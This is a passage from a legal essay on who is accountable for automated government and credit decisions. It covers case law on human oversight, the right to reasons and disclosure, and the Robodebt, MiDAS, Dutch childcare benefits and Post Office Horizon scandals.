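This makes it hard to prove that an official merely adopted a model's answer. Many benefit decisions also begin without a hearing, so the *Morgan* duty may not apply until someone appeals. But software supplies a kind of evidence that was missing in the 1930s. A log may record when Joan's caseworker opened her file, if at all, and how much time passed before the click. A judge can read the log without asking anyone what they were thinking. If it shows that the file stayed closed, the agency will struggle to argue that the caseworker considered its contents.

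### A letter that was not a decision

The *Morgan* cases are about how a decision was made, on the assumption that somebody made one. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax agency successfully argued that there had been no decision at all.

Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January, and that this included the interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, had never decided to waive anything, and was still owed interest.

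Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not considered waiving the interest and had not seen the finished letter before it went out. The judges therefore found that no decision had been made that could bind the office.

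Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that agencies already make large numbers of decisions with little or no human thought, and argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Pintarich had received a letter that any reasonable person would have taken for a decision, from the body with power to make one. In Kerr's view, officials should not be able to disown such a letter because what their computer produced differed from what they thought. Australia's highest court, the High Court, declined to hear an appeal.

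The majority's position is easier to defend in the case of a typing error. If a clerk accidentally adds a zero to a refund letter, most people would not want the treasury to pay ten times the amount. But a clerk who mistypes a figure has usually decided on a different one. As an agency automates more of its work, its staff form fewer views about individual cases, so on the majority's test it makes fewer decisions and can disown more of its letters. Pintarich had no way to find out what the officer was thinking, and had already borrowed the money.

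An agency would have less reason to use this argument for a refusal. If Joan's letter was not a decision, the agency has not yet decided her claim, and she could ask a court to make it do so. However, many rights of appeal exist only against a decision, so an agency might tell her that she has nothing to appeal against.

### Letting the computer stand in for the official

Legislatures can avoid much of this by saying in advance whose decision it is. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs under their control to make any decision the head could make, and treats those decisions as the head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf if an officer is responsible for its operation.

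Laws like these help accountability in one way, because an agency that relies on one can no longer deny that it made the decision. They do not make the decision correct or reasonable, and a court can still set it aside. Such a law would not necessarily have helped Pintarich, because the tax office had set up its program to write letters and could have argued that the program was never meant to decide anything about interest.

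Where no statute mentions computers, British ministers may be tempted to rely on the *Carltona* principle. In 1943 the food company Carltona challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that an official's decision is the minister's own, since no minister could attend personally to everything the law assigns to ministers. The minister must, however, answer to Parliament for what officials do and for giving a task to someone too junior.

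The principle rests on responsible officials exercising judgement, so it may not cover an automated system, even though a minister can answer to Parliament for a bad computer as well as for a bad civil servant. Sometimes even an official cannot act in the minister's place. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that an order detaining Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had considered it, when the law required the Secretary of State to do so personally.

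Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, warns against assuming that *Carltona* extends to machines, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. Lord Sales sits on the UK Supreme Court, but this was a conference paper and is not binding. He says officials should first ask whether they have the legal power to use software to make the decision. He leaves open whether an automated output is legally a "decision", the issue that divided the judges in *Pintarich*.

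English law is stricter than *Consumers' Research* about advice that an official always follows. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary acted unlawfully by serving as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Two cases about cinemas show that a small change may make such an arrangement lawful. In 1921 a court struck down a council's licence condition that banned any film the British Board of Film Censors had not passed, because it gave the council's decision to a private body. A few years later another court upheld a similar condition that allowed the council to permit a film the board had not passed.

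Sales would ask for more than a power to overrule the AI system. An official who uses one should be able to show that the oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the result, and that they considered all the relevant data. Where a power calls for discretion, Sales suggests that the system might be limited to raising "red flags" for a person to examine. Joan's caseworker, who has a score, a finished letter and a few minutes, would have trouble meeting any of these requirements.

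Sales also considers a broader answer, that whatever a computer does is the act of the authority that chose to use it. This would have helped Pintarich, and it resembles Judge McMahon's rule about ChatGPT. But it settles only who is responsible. If a minister had no power to decide by computer, the decision would still be unlawful, and the minister would be responsible for it. Sales suggests that if the authority cannot explain how the system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again.

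## What must the affected person be told?

A judge may not see an agency's reasons until months or years after a decision. Joan needs them much sooner, because she has to decide whether to appeal. She can't point out that her payroll record is old if nobody tells her that her working hours counted against her.

How much an organisation must tell the affected person depends on where she lives and what she asked for. In the United States, the Constitution requires government bodies to tell people enough to find and contest a mistake, but usually only when the decision takes away something the law already gives them. European data protection law also covers companies, and it requires the most disclosure when a machine effectively made the decision. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use. These laws rarely entitle anyone to see a model's code,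 but they also give little protection to an organisation that says its model is secret or too complex to explain.

### The *Mathews* balance

The Fourteenth Amendment bars American states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. "Property" includes a benefit or public job that the law entitles someone to keep. A person with no protected interest of this kind has no constitutional right to an explanation. In 2016, for example, a federal court in Tennessee held that teachers had no protected interest in performance bonuses, so they could not use due process to challenge the scores used to award them. Joan might face a similar objection because she has only applied for help. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have a protected interest, though many lower courts say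 they do if the law entitles everyone who meets the criteria to the benefit.

Where there is a protected interest, courts decide what procedure it requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

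George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability payments. He lost because the Court thought the medical reports were fairly reliable and he could have a full hearing later. So the test can also justify giving people fewer protections. When software makes the decision, the likelihood of a mistake tends to matter most. Errors in a secret score are hard to notice, and telling someone which facts went into it usually takes little effort.

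### Scores that teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the improvement in a teacher's pupils' test results with the state average. It then divides the teacher's score by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is:

index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

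An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. If the standard error was 2, a teacher who scored −4.02 had an index of −2.01 and got the lowest rating, while one who scored −3.98 had an index of −1.99 and got the next rating up. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such results. But the district used these scores to define effectiveness, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

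In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead. The district had not checked the teachers' scores, and SAS would not show its code to the district or the teachers. The teachers' expert had much more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the results.

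Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they appealed, the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that the controllers had a right to test the evidence themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's usual methods was no substitute. Houston had likewise given its teachers a general description of EVAAS. The teachers' scores also depended on one another, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all of them to verify her own. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

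The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but wrote that if a public body makes "high stakes employment decisions based on secret algorithms" without minimum due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy without exposing the secrets. This seems fair to both the vendor and the teachers, since SAS never had to disclose anything and the district chose to buy a product it could not explain.

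Smith did not find that the scores were wrong. He dismissed the teachers' claims that the system was irrational, too vague and a violation of equal protection, noting that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The due process claim still needed a trial, but the two sides settled first. According to a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

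### Budgets in Idaho and care hours in Arkansas

Idaho's software was much simpler. The state sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives at home with help from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. An assessor records the person's needs, and a program adds or subtracts a fixed sum for each answer. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The program took off $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

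The state sent people an itemised copy of this calculation, but did not tell them why their budget was lower than the year before. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the notices inadequate for that reason. The participants alleged in a complaint, posted online by the civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho (2019), that some budgets had fallen by as much as 42% and that the state called its methods "secrets".

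In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho went further and held that the program was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had begun with 3,512 past records, but so many contained errors or gaps that it could use only 733 to build the program. One of its managers estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the program gave them. The state had never checked how many people received too little.

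Judge Lynn Winmill also used the *Mathews* balance to settle a dispute over a copyrighted booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn to give the right answers. Winmill thought the risk of wrongly cutting someone's support outweighed these concerns, especially as the state could limit the release to the relevant pages and a court order could stop people from passing them on.

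Winmill also required the state to define the "health and safety" test it used in appeals and to make sure each participant had a suitable person committed to helping them. One service coordinator had testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid needed. In 2016 the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued said the algorithm had cut their care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A summary on the legal research site Midpage lists going without food and staying in soiled clothing among the consequences.

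In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts. The court relied on a state law about announcing new rules, though commentators often group the case with the due process rulings. The state had probably broken that law, because its public notice did not properly disclose the switch to an algorithm. The ruling therefore protects the public's right to hear about a system before an agency adopts it, rather than an individual's right to an explanation afterwards.

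In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a due process case about the same algorithm, a federal judge had already ordered Arkansas to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit recounts that order in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), which concerned a newer assessment system. The appeals court held that people have a "clearly established" right to adequate notice when they lose benefits. American officials are usually immune from personal claims for damages unless they violated such a right. The court assumed at that stage that the allegations were true, and the officials could claim immunity again later. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side that appears to describe this case, says the state then settled for almost $500,000 and promised to explain its cuts better.

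### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said Loomis had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend by comparing them with similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. When refusing probation, the judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision.

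Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the scores were accurate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as how many times police had arrested him, and that the sentencing judge had seen no more of the program than he had. It also reasoned that the scores had not determined the sentence, because other factors supported it.

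The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Each report must also warn in writing that the company has invoked secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors, that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

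These safeguards look weak. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not check whether the program had processed the right number correctly. A judge who is told that the method is secret still does not know how much less weight to give the score. After Loomis challenged his sentence, the sentencing judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. A court reviewing a federal agency's decision would be wary of a reason offered that late, although this judge had mentioned other grounds at the original hearing.

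Loomis faced prison and lost, while the teachers faced losing their jobs and won, so the stakes do not explain the results. The more important difference is how far the score determined the decision. Software set the budget in Idaho and the hours in Arkansas. Houston claimed its scores were only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but its own targets and dismissal letters contradicted this. The Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis's judge had independent reasons for the sentence.

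This gives organisations an incentive to describe every score as "one factor", even if staff nearly always follow it. The Houston teachers could disprove that description with the district's internal documents, but a single defendant will rarely have comparable evidence of how closely a judge follows the scores.

The courts also differed on whether secrecy should disadvantage the organisation or the affected person. Idaho had to find a safe way to disclose the booklet, and Houston could no longer count on using scores it could not explain. In Wisconsin, the disadvantage fell on the defendant, because the court kept using the company's product even though the company kept its secret.

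### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision.

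Two organisations might seem to escape these rules if one produces a score and the other makes the decision. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the lenders who used its scores, according to the National Law Review.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which could not meet it, rather than on SCHUFA, which could. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

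If Joan lived in Germany, the ruling might help her against the vendor as well as the agency. An agency that refuses everyone who scores below 45 draws strongly on the score, so the vendor could not defend itself simply by saying that its product only makes recommendations. But the Court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and a lender that really weighs other evidence may fall outside the rule. The judges also sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

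In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Explaining what the software actually did

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because CK had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

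The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used and how. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and sending a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by saying how much the result would have changed with different data. Joan's agency could do this by telling her that an up-to-date payroll record would have raised her score from 38 to 52.

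Because of the word "actually", a leaflet about how credit scoring generally works would not meet the standard, and neither would a plausible explanation that does not match what the software did. A company that uses a language model to write its explanations would need a way to check that they are true.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). The law blog datenschutz notizen reports that the judgment makes unlawful an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret. The company therefore no longer decides for itself whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. But the process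 can be slow. CK's case reached the CJEU in 2022, and the court didn't rule until 2025.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, whether or not a machine made the decision alone. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for public benefits, hiring and credit. Anyone seriously affected by the decision may ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Joan's agency would owe her this explanation even if a caseworker had studied her file. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so it would mainly fill the gaps that Article 22 leaves.

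Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 arguably already applies because it is in a different chapter from those duties, but it relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. A cautious organisation would prepare now to give explanations, though it may be hard to force an organisation to give them before December 2027.

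### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before anyone used machine learning to assess applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be the principal ones. A lender could cite "length of employment" if that was a main reason, but failing "to achieve a qualifying score" is not specific enough.

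In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the Act, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that the algorithm's opacity is no defence. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a standard list if that reason did not reflect the actual basis for their decision. The circulars are only guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without asking Congress, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

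These notices leave a lot out. A refused applicant may learn that a short employment history counted against them without learning how much longer it needed to be. With a complex model, different feature-attribution methods may identify different principal reasons. Still, the rule deals more directly with the excuse that nobody can explain the model than the American due process cases do. It applies to private lenders, and the applicant does not have to prove any entitlement to the loan.

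### Where there is no general duty

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The House of Lords said so in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), but it also held that fairness can require reasons in a particular case. The Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why they must serve a certain number of years before he would consider releasing them. Without the reasons, they could not tell whether he had made a mistake.

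Statutes cover much of the rest. People who claim social security benefits, for instance, can usually ask for a written statement of reasons, and many tribunals must explain their decisions. Data protection law also helps. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The new rules allow more such decisions, but an organisation that makes a significant one without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it, let them contest it and provide human intervention if they ask.

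A public body that gives no reasons also takes a risk. In a 1989 case about the company Lonrho, the House of Lords said that if all the known facts point overwhelmingly towards a different decision, a court may infer that a minister who gives no reasons had no rational ones. Joan could use this argument in Britain, because her current payslips plainly show that her hours have halved. It would be little help to someone whose case was finely balanced, and that person may need an explanation even more.

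### When nobody can change the result

People who win an explanation sometimes get nothing else. In Idaho, a hearing officer could send a disputed plan back to the official who had rejected it, but could not change the budget or approve the services. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system but has still not put a fair one in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. Houston warned its teachers that it would not promptly correct a wrong score even after someone had found the error.

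The Arkansas plaintiffs in *Elder* had a right to state-funded care until their hearing if they appealed in time. The state stopped paying anyway, by mistake according to its officials, and three people went without care for between two and three months. A better-written notice would not have prevented this. The state restored their services after they sued or their lawyer contacted it.

Explanations are still useful, though. Idaho once had staff who could reconsider the budgets its program set, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. To make a good case for more money, a participant had to know what the program had got wrong. Information about the program also helped people who could not have won alone. When Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers about $400,000 in fees, he included their work on the program because understanding it had been "crucial" to the arguments that succeeded.

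Loomis had the opposite problem from the people in Idaho. The court had the power to change his sentence, but he could not show whether the score was wrong.

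## Who answered when automated systems wronged thousands of people?

The Loomis case concerned one defendant's score. When a system makes the same mistake thousands of times, its victims can share lawyers and evidence, and auditors, journalists and parliaments may start asking questions. That should make it harder for an organisation to blame the machine.

After four large failures, in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain, public bodies eventually had to admit fault and pay. But the money came years late, mostly from taxpayers, and few of the people in charge were penalised. Three of the systems were ordinary programs, and only the Dutch one used a trained model.

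| | What the software did | Type of software | Main period | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged yearly income to calculate benefit debts | Simple program | 2015–2019 | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Compared records and issued fraud findings | Written rules | 2013–2015 | More than 40,000 wrongful findings |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Scored claims so that staff could check the riskiest | Trained model | 2013–2019 | More than 26,000 families |
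| Horizon, Britain | Kept the accounts of post office branches | Conventional accounting software | 1999–2015 | More than 900 prosecuted, and thousands more out of pocket |

### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt used only arithmetic. The welfare department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Beach (2026) sets out the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

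Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of

(1,000 − 100) × 0.50 × 13 fortnights = A$5,850

although she owes nothing. The department would then ask her to explain the discrepancy, and if she couldn't, it would record a debt. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so some people needed payslips that were many years old. The department recovered the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 overnight despite having agreed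 a payment plan, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) recounts. In all, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion that it had no right to, and collected about A$751 million of it.

Anyone with a calculator could repeat what the system did, so officials could not say that nobody understood it. They defended income averaging as established and lawful. In March 2019 the department's head, Renée Leon, told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain". By then an appeals tribunal had rejected the method many times, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. The tribunal's decisions settled only the individual cases. An appeal might have produced a ruling that applied to everyone, but the department did not appeal.

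The scheme ended only after two people took the department to the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case and stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later admitted in a class action that it had no proper legal basis for those debts, according to the court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, then investigated who had known. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

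The class action had already produced about A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. Evidence from the royal commission made it possible to reopen that settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, the average share is roughly A$3,500. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to finish by March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

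The inquiries did identify individuals. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Leon and a previous head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, committed 25 of the breaches. Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. The commissioner wrote that "simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it". The commissioner could recommend sanctions, such as fines and demotions, for only four of the twelve, and one of the four retired before any took effect. The other eight had already left the public service and must disclose the finding if they apply to work there again within five years.

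In March 2026 the federal anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), reported on six people the royal commission had referred to it and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had deliberately misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Investigators who can force witnesses to answer often cannot pass those answers to prosecutors, so Australia got a fuller explanation of Robodebt partly by giving up some chance of punishment.

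The most senior politician among the six was Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this cleared him of misleading cabinet. According to AAP, he blamed the department, whose advice and assurances to ministers "were wrong". Ministers were blaming civil servants for bad advice long before computers existed, and that excuse worked better here than anything Australian officials said about their software.

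### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Sometimes it spread three months' wages evenly over thirteen weeks, repeating Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

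The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after workers and a trade union sued in federal court. The state later reviewed 40,195 findings that the program had made alone and 22,589 that involved staff. It reversed 85% of the first group and 44% of the second, or about 44,000 findings altogether. The staff may have caught some errors, though their cases may also have been different to begin with. Even with staff involved, almost half of the fraud findings did not hold up.

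When victims sought compensation, Michigan's lawyers used arguments that would have applied equally if clerks had made every finding. One was that anyone suing the state had to give notice within six months of the claim arising. In December 2014 the agency found that Grant Bauserman had committed fraud, and in June 2015 it took his tax refund. He sued that September. A state appeals court ruled in 2017 that he was too late because the six months ran from the finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the time ran from the loss of the money. It let Bauserman and a second claimant continue but held that a third had missed the deadline.

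The state then argued that nobody could claim damages from it for violating the due process guarantee in its own constitution. It lost 4–3 in 2022 and agreed that October to pay $20 million. It had already refunded about $21 million. If one judge had voted the other way, the victims might have recovered the money the agency took but nothing for the bankruptcies and ruined credit that followed.

In *Cahoo*, another group of claimants sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on the system, including SAS, which also supplied the scores Houston used to rate its teachers. The officials claimed qualified immunity, as the Arkansas officials did in *Elder*. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the region refused to dismiss the due process claim on that ground. People's right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their property was clear long before MiDAS, and the complaint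 alleged that these officials had helped run a system that gave them neither. The novelty of the software therefore did not protect the officials at that stage. But the court was deciding only whether the allegations could go forward, and no official or vendor appears to have lost a final judgment over MiDAS. The agency's director moved to another state job in 2017.

### A risk model and an all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands

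The Dutch case is the only one of the four in which officials could truthfully have said they did not understand the system, because the tax authority's staff did not know why its model flagged a claim. The model's score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The model helped choose whom officials would investigate, but much of the damage came from the amounts families had to repay, which the model did not decide. Suppose a family received €12,000 in benefit for a year in which it should have contributed €2,000 of its own, but could prove it had paid only €1,900. A penalty proportionate to this 5% shortfall might have been 5% of the benefit, or €600, but the authority would have demanded all €12,000. It believed the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019. The authority also investigated whole childcare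 agencies at once and stopped payments to their customers, so some families came under suspicion without a high score from the model.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that it had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and members of parliament saw the memo only in 2020. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. A few lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter until a parliamentary committee held hearings in late 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law.

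Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. In Australia, the opposition politician Shorten (2021) cited this as an example and complained that Morrison had not sacked or demoted a single minister over Robodebt. The resignation was a real political consequence, but milder than it looked from abroad, because an election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, had resigned over the affair in 2019. The economy minister, Eric Wiebes, who had previously held Snel's post, left office immediately in 2021.

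Dutch prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution when it carries out governmental tasks such as this one. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist. Both fines moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government promised each wronged family at least €30,000. By early 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied and the authorities had accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims, well above the original estimate. Many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. By then Palmen had become the junior minister responsible for paying them.

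### Britain's Post Office trusted the computer

Horizon, accounting software built and run by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded sales and cash in post office branches but made no decisions about anyone. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, generally had to cover any shortfall it showed.

Some shortfalls came from software errors. In one fault that became known in 2015, the screen could freeze while a branch was recording a delivery of cash, and Horizon recorded the delivery again each time the user pressed the key again. A subpostmaster who received £8,000 and pressed the key four times had £32,000 in the accounts and £8,000 in the safe, so Horizon showed £24,000 missing.

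The Post Office prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, and other authorities brought further cases. Some defendants went to prison. In its own cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It told courts and the public that Horizon was "robust", and told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Unlike a welfare agency that protects its staff by saying "the system decided", the Post Office blamed people to protect its confidence in Horizon.

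The law of evidence made this easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. That presumption is sensible for a parking meter, but it meant that a subpostmaster had to find evidence of faults in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Both organisations had strong reasons to believe, or say they believed, that there were no faults. The government began consulting on changes to the presumption in 2025.

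The Post Office had reason to doubt its evidence well before the courts did. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose Horizon faults he knew about when giving evidence in its prosecutions. The Post Office soon stopped most prosecutions based on Horizon. It did not tell people already convicted about the advice, and they learned of it more than seven years later.

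A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office had just settled the case for £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the firm that funded the lawsuit, leaving each claimant around £20,000 on average. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. Hundreds more stood until 2024, when Parliament quashed them by statute, a few months after a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry.

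By the middle of 2025 the government and the Post Office, which the government owns, had paid more than £1 billion in redress. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid. That July, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair. It also found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes. Paula Vennells, a former Post Office chief executive, had lost a royal honour. The police were investigating several suspects but did not expect trials before 2028, more than twenty years after some of the original prosecutions.

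### What automation added

Automation increased the number of victims. Before Robodebt, Australian staff reviewed roughly 20,000 suspicious cases a year. The automated scheme started about that many every week at its height. An official applying the same unlawful averaging by hand would have wronged far fewer people before the first appeals were decided. Software also let agencies save money by moving work to the people they accused. Asking a former shop assistant for old payslips costs the agency almost nothing, while phoning her employer takes staff time.

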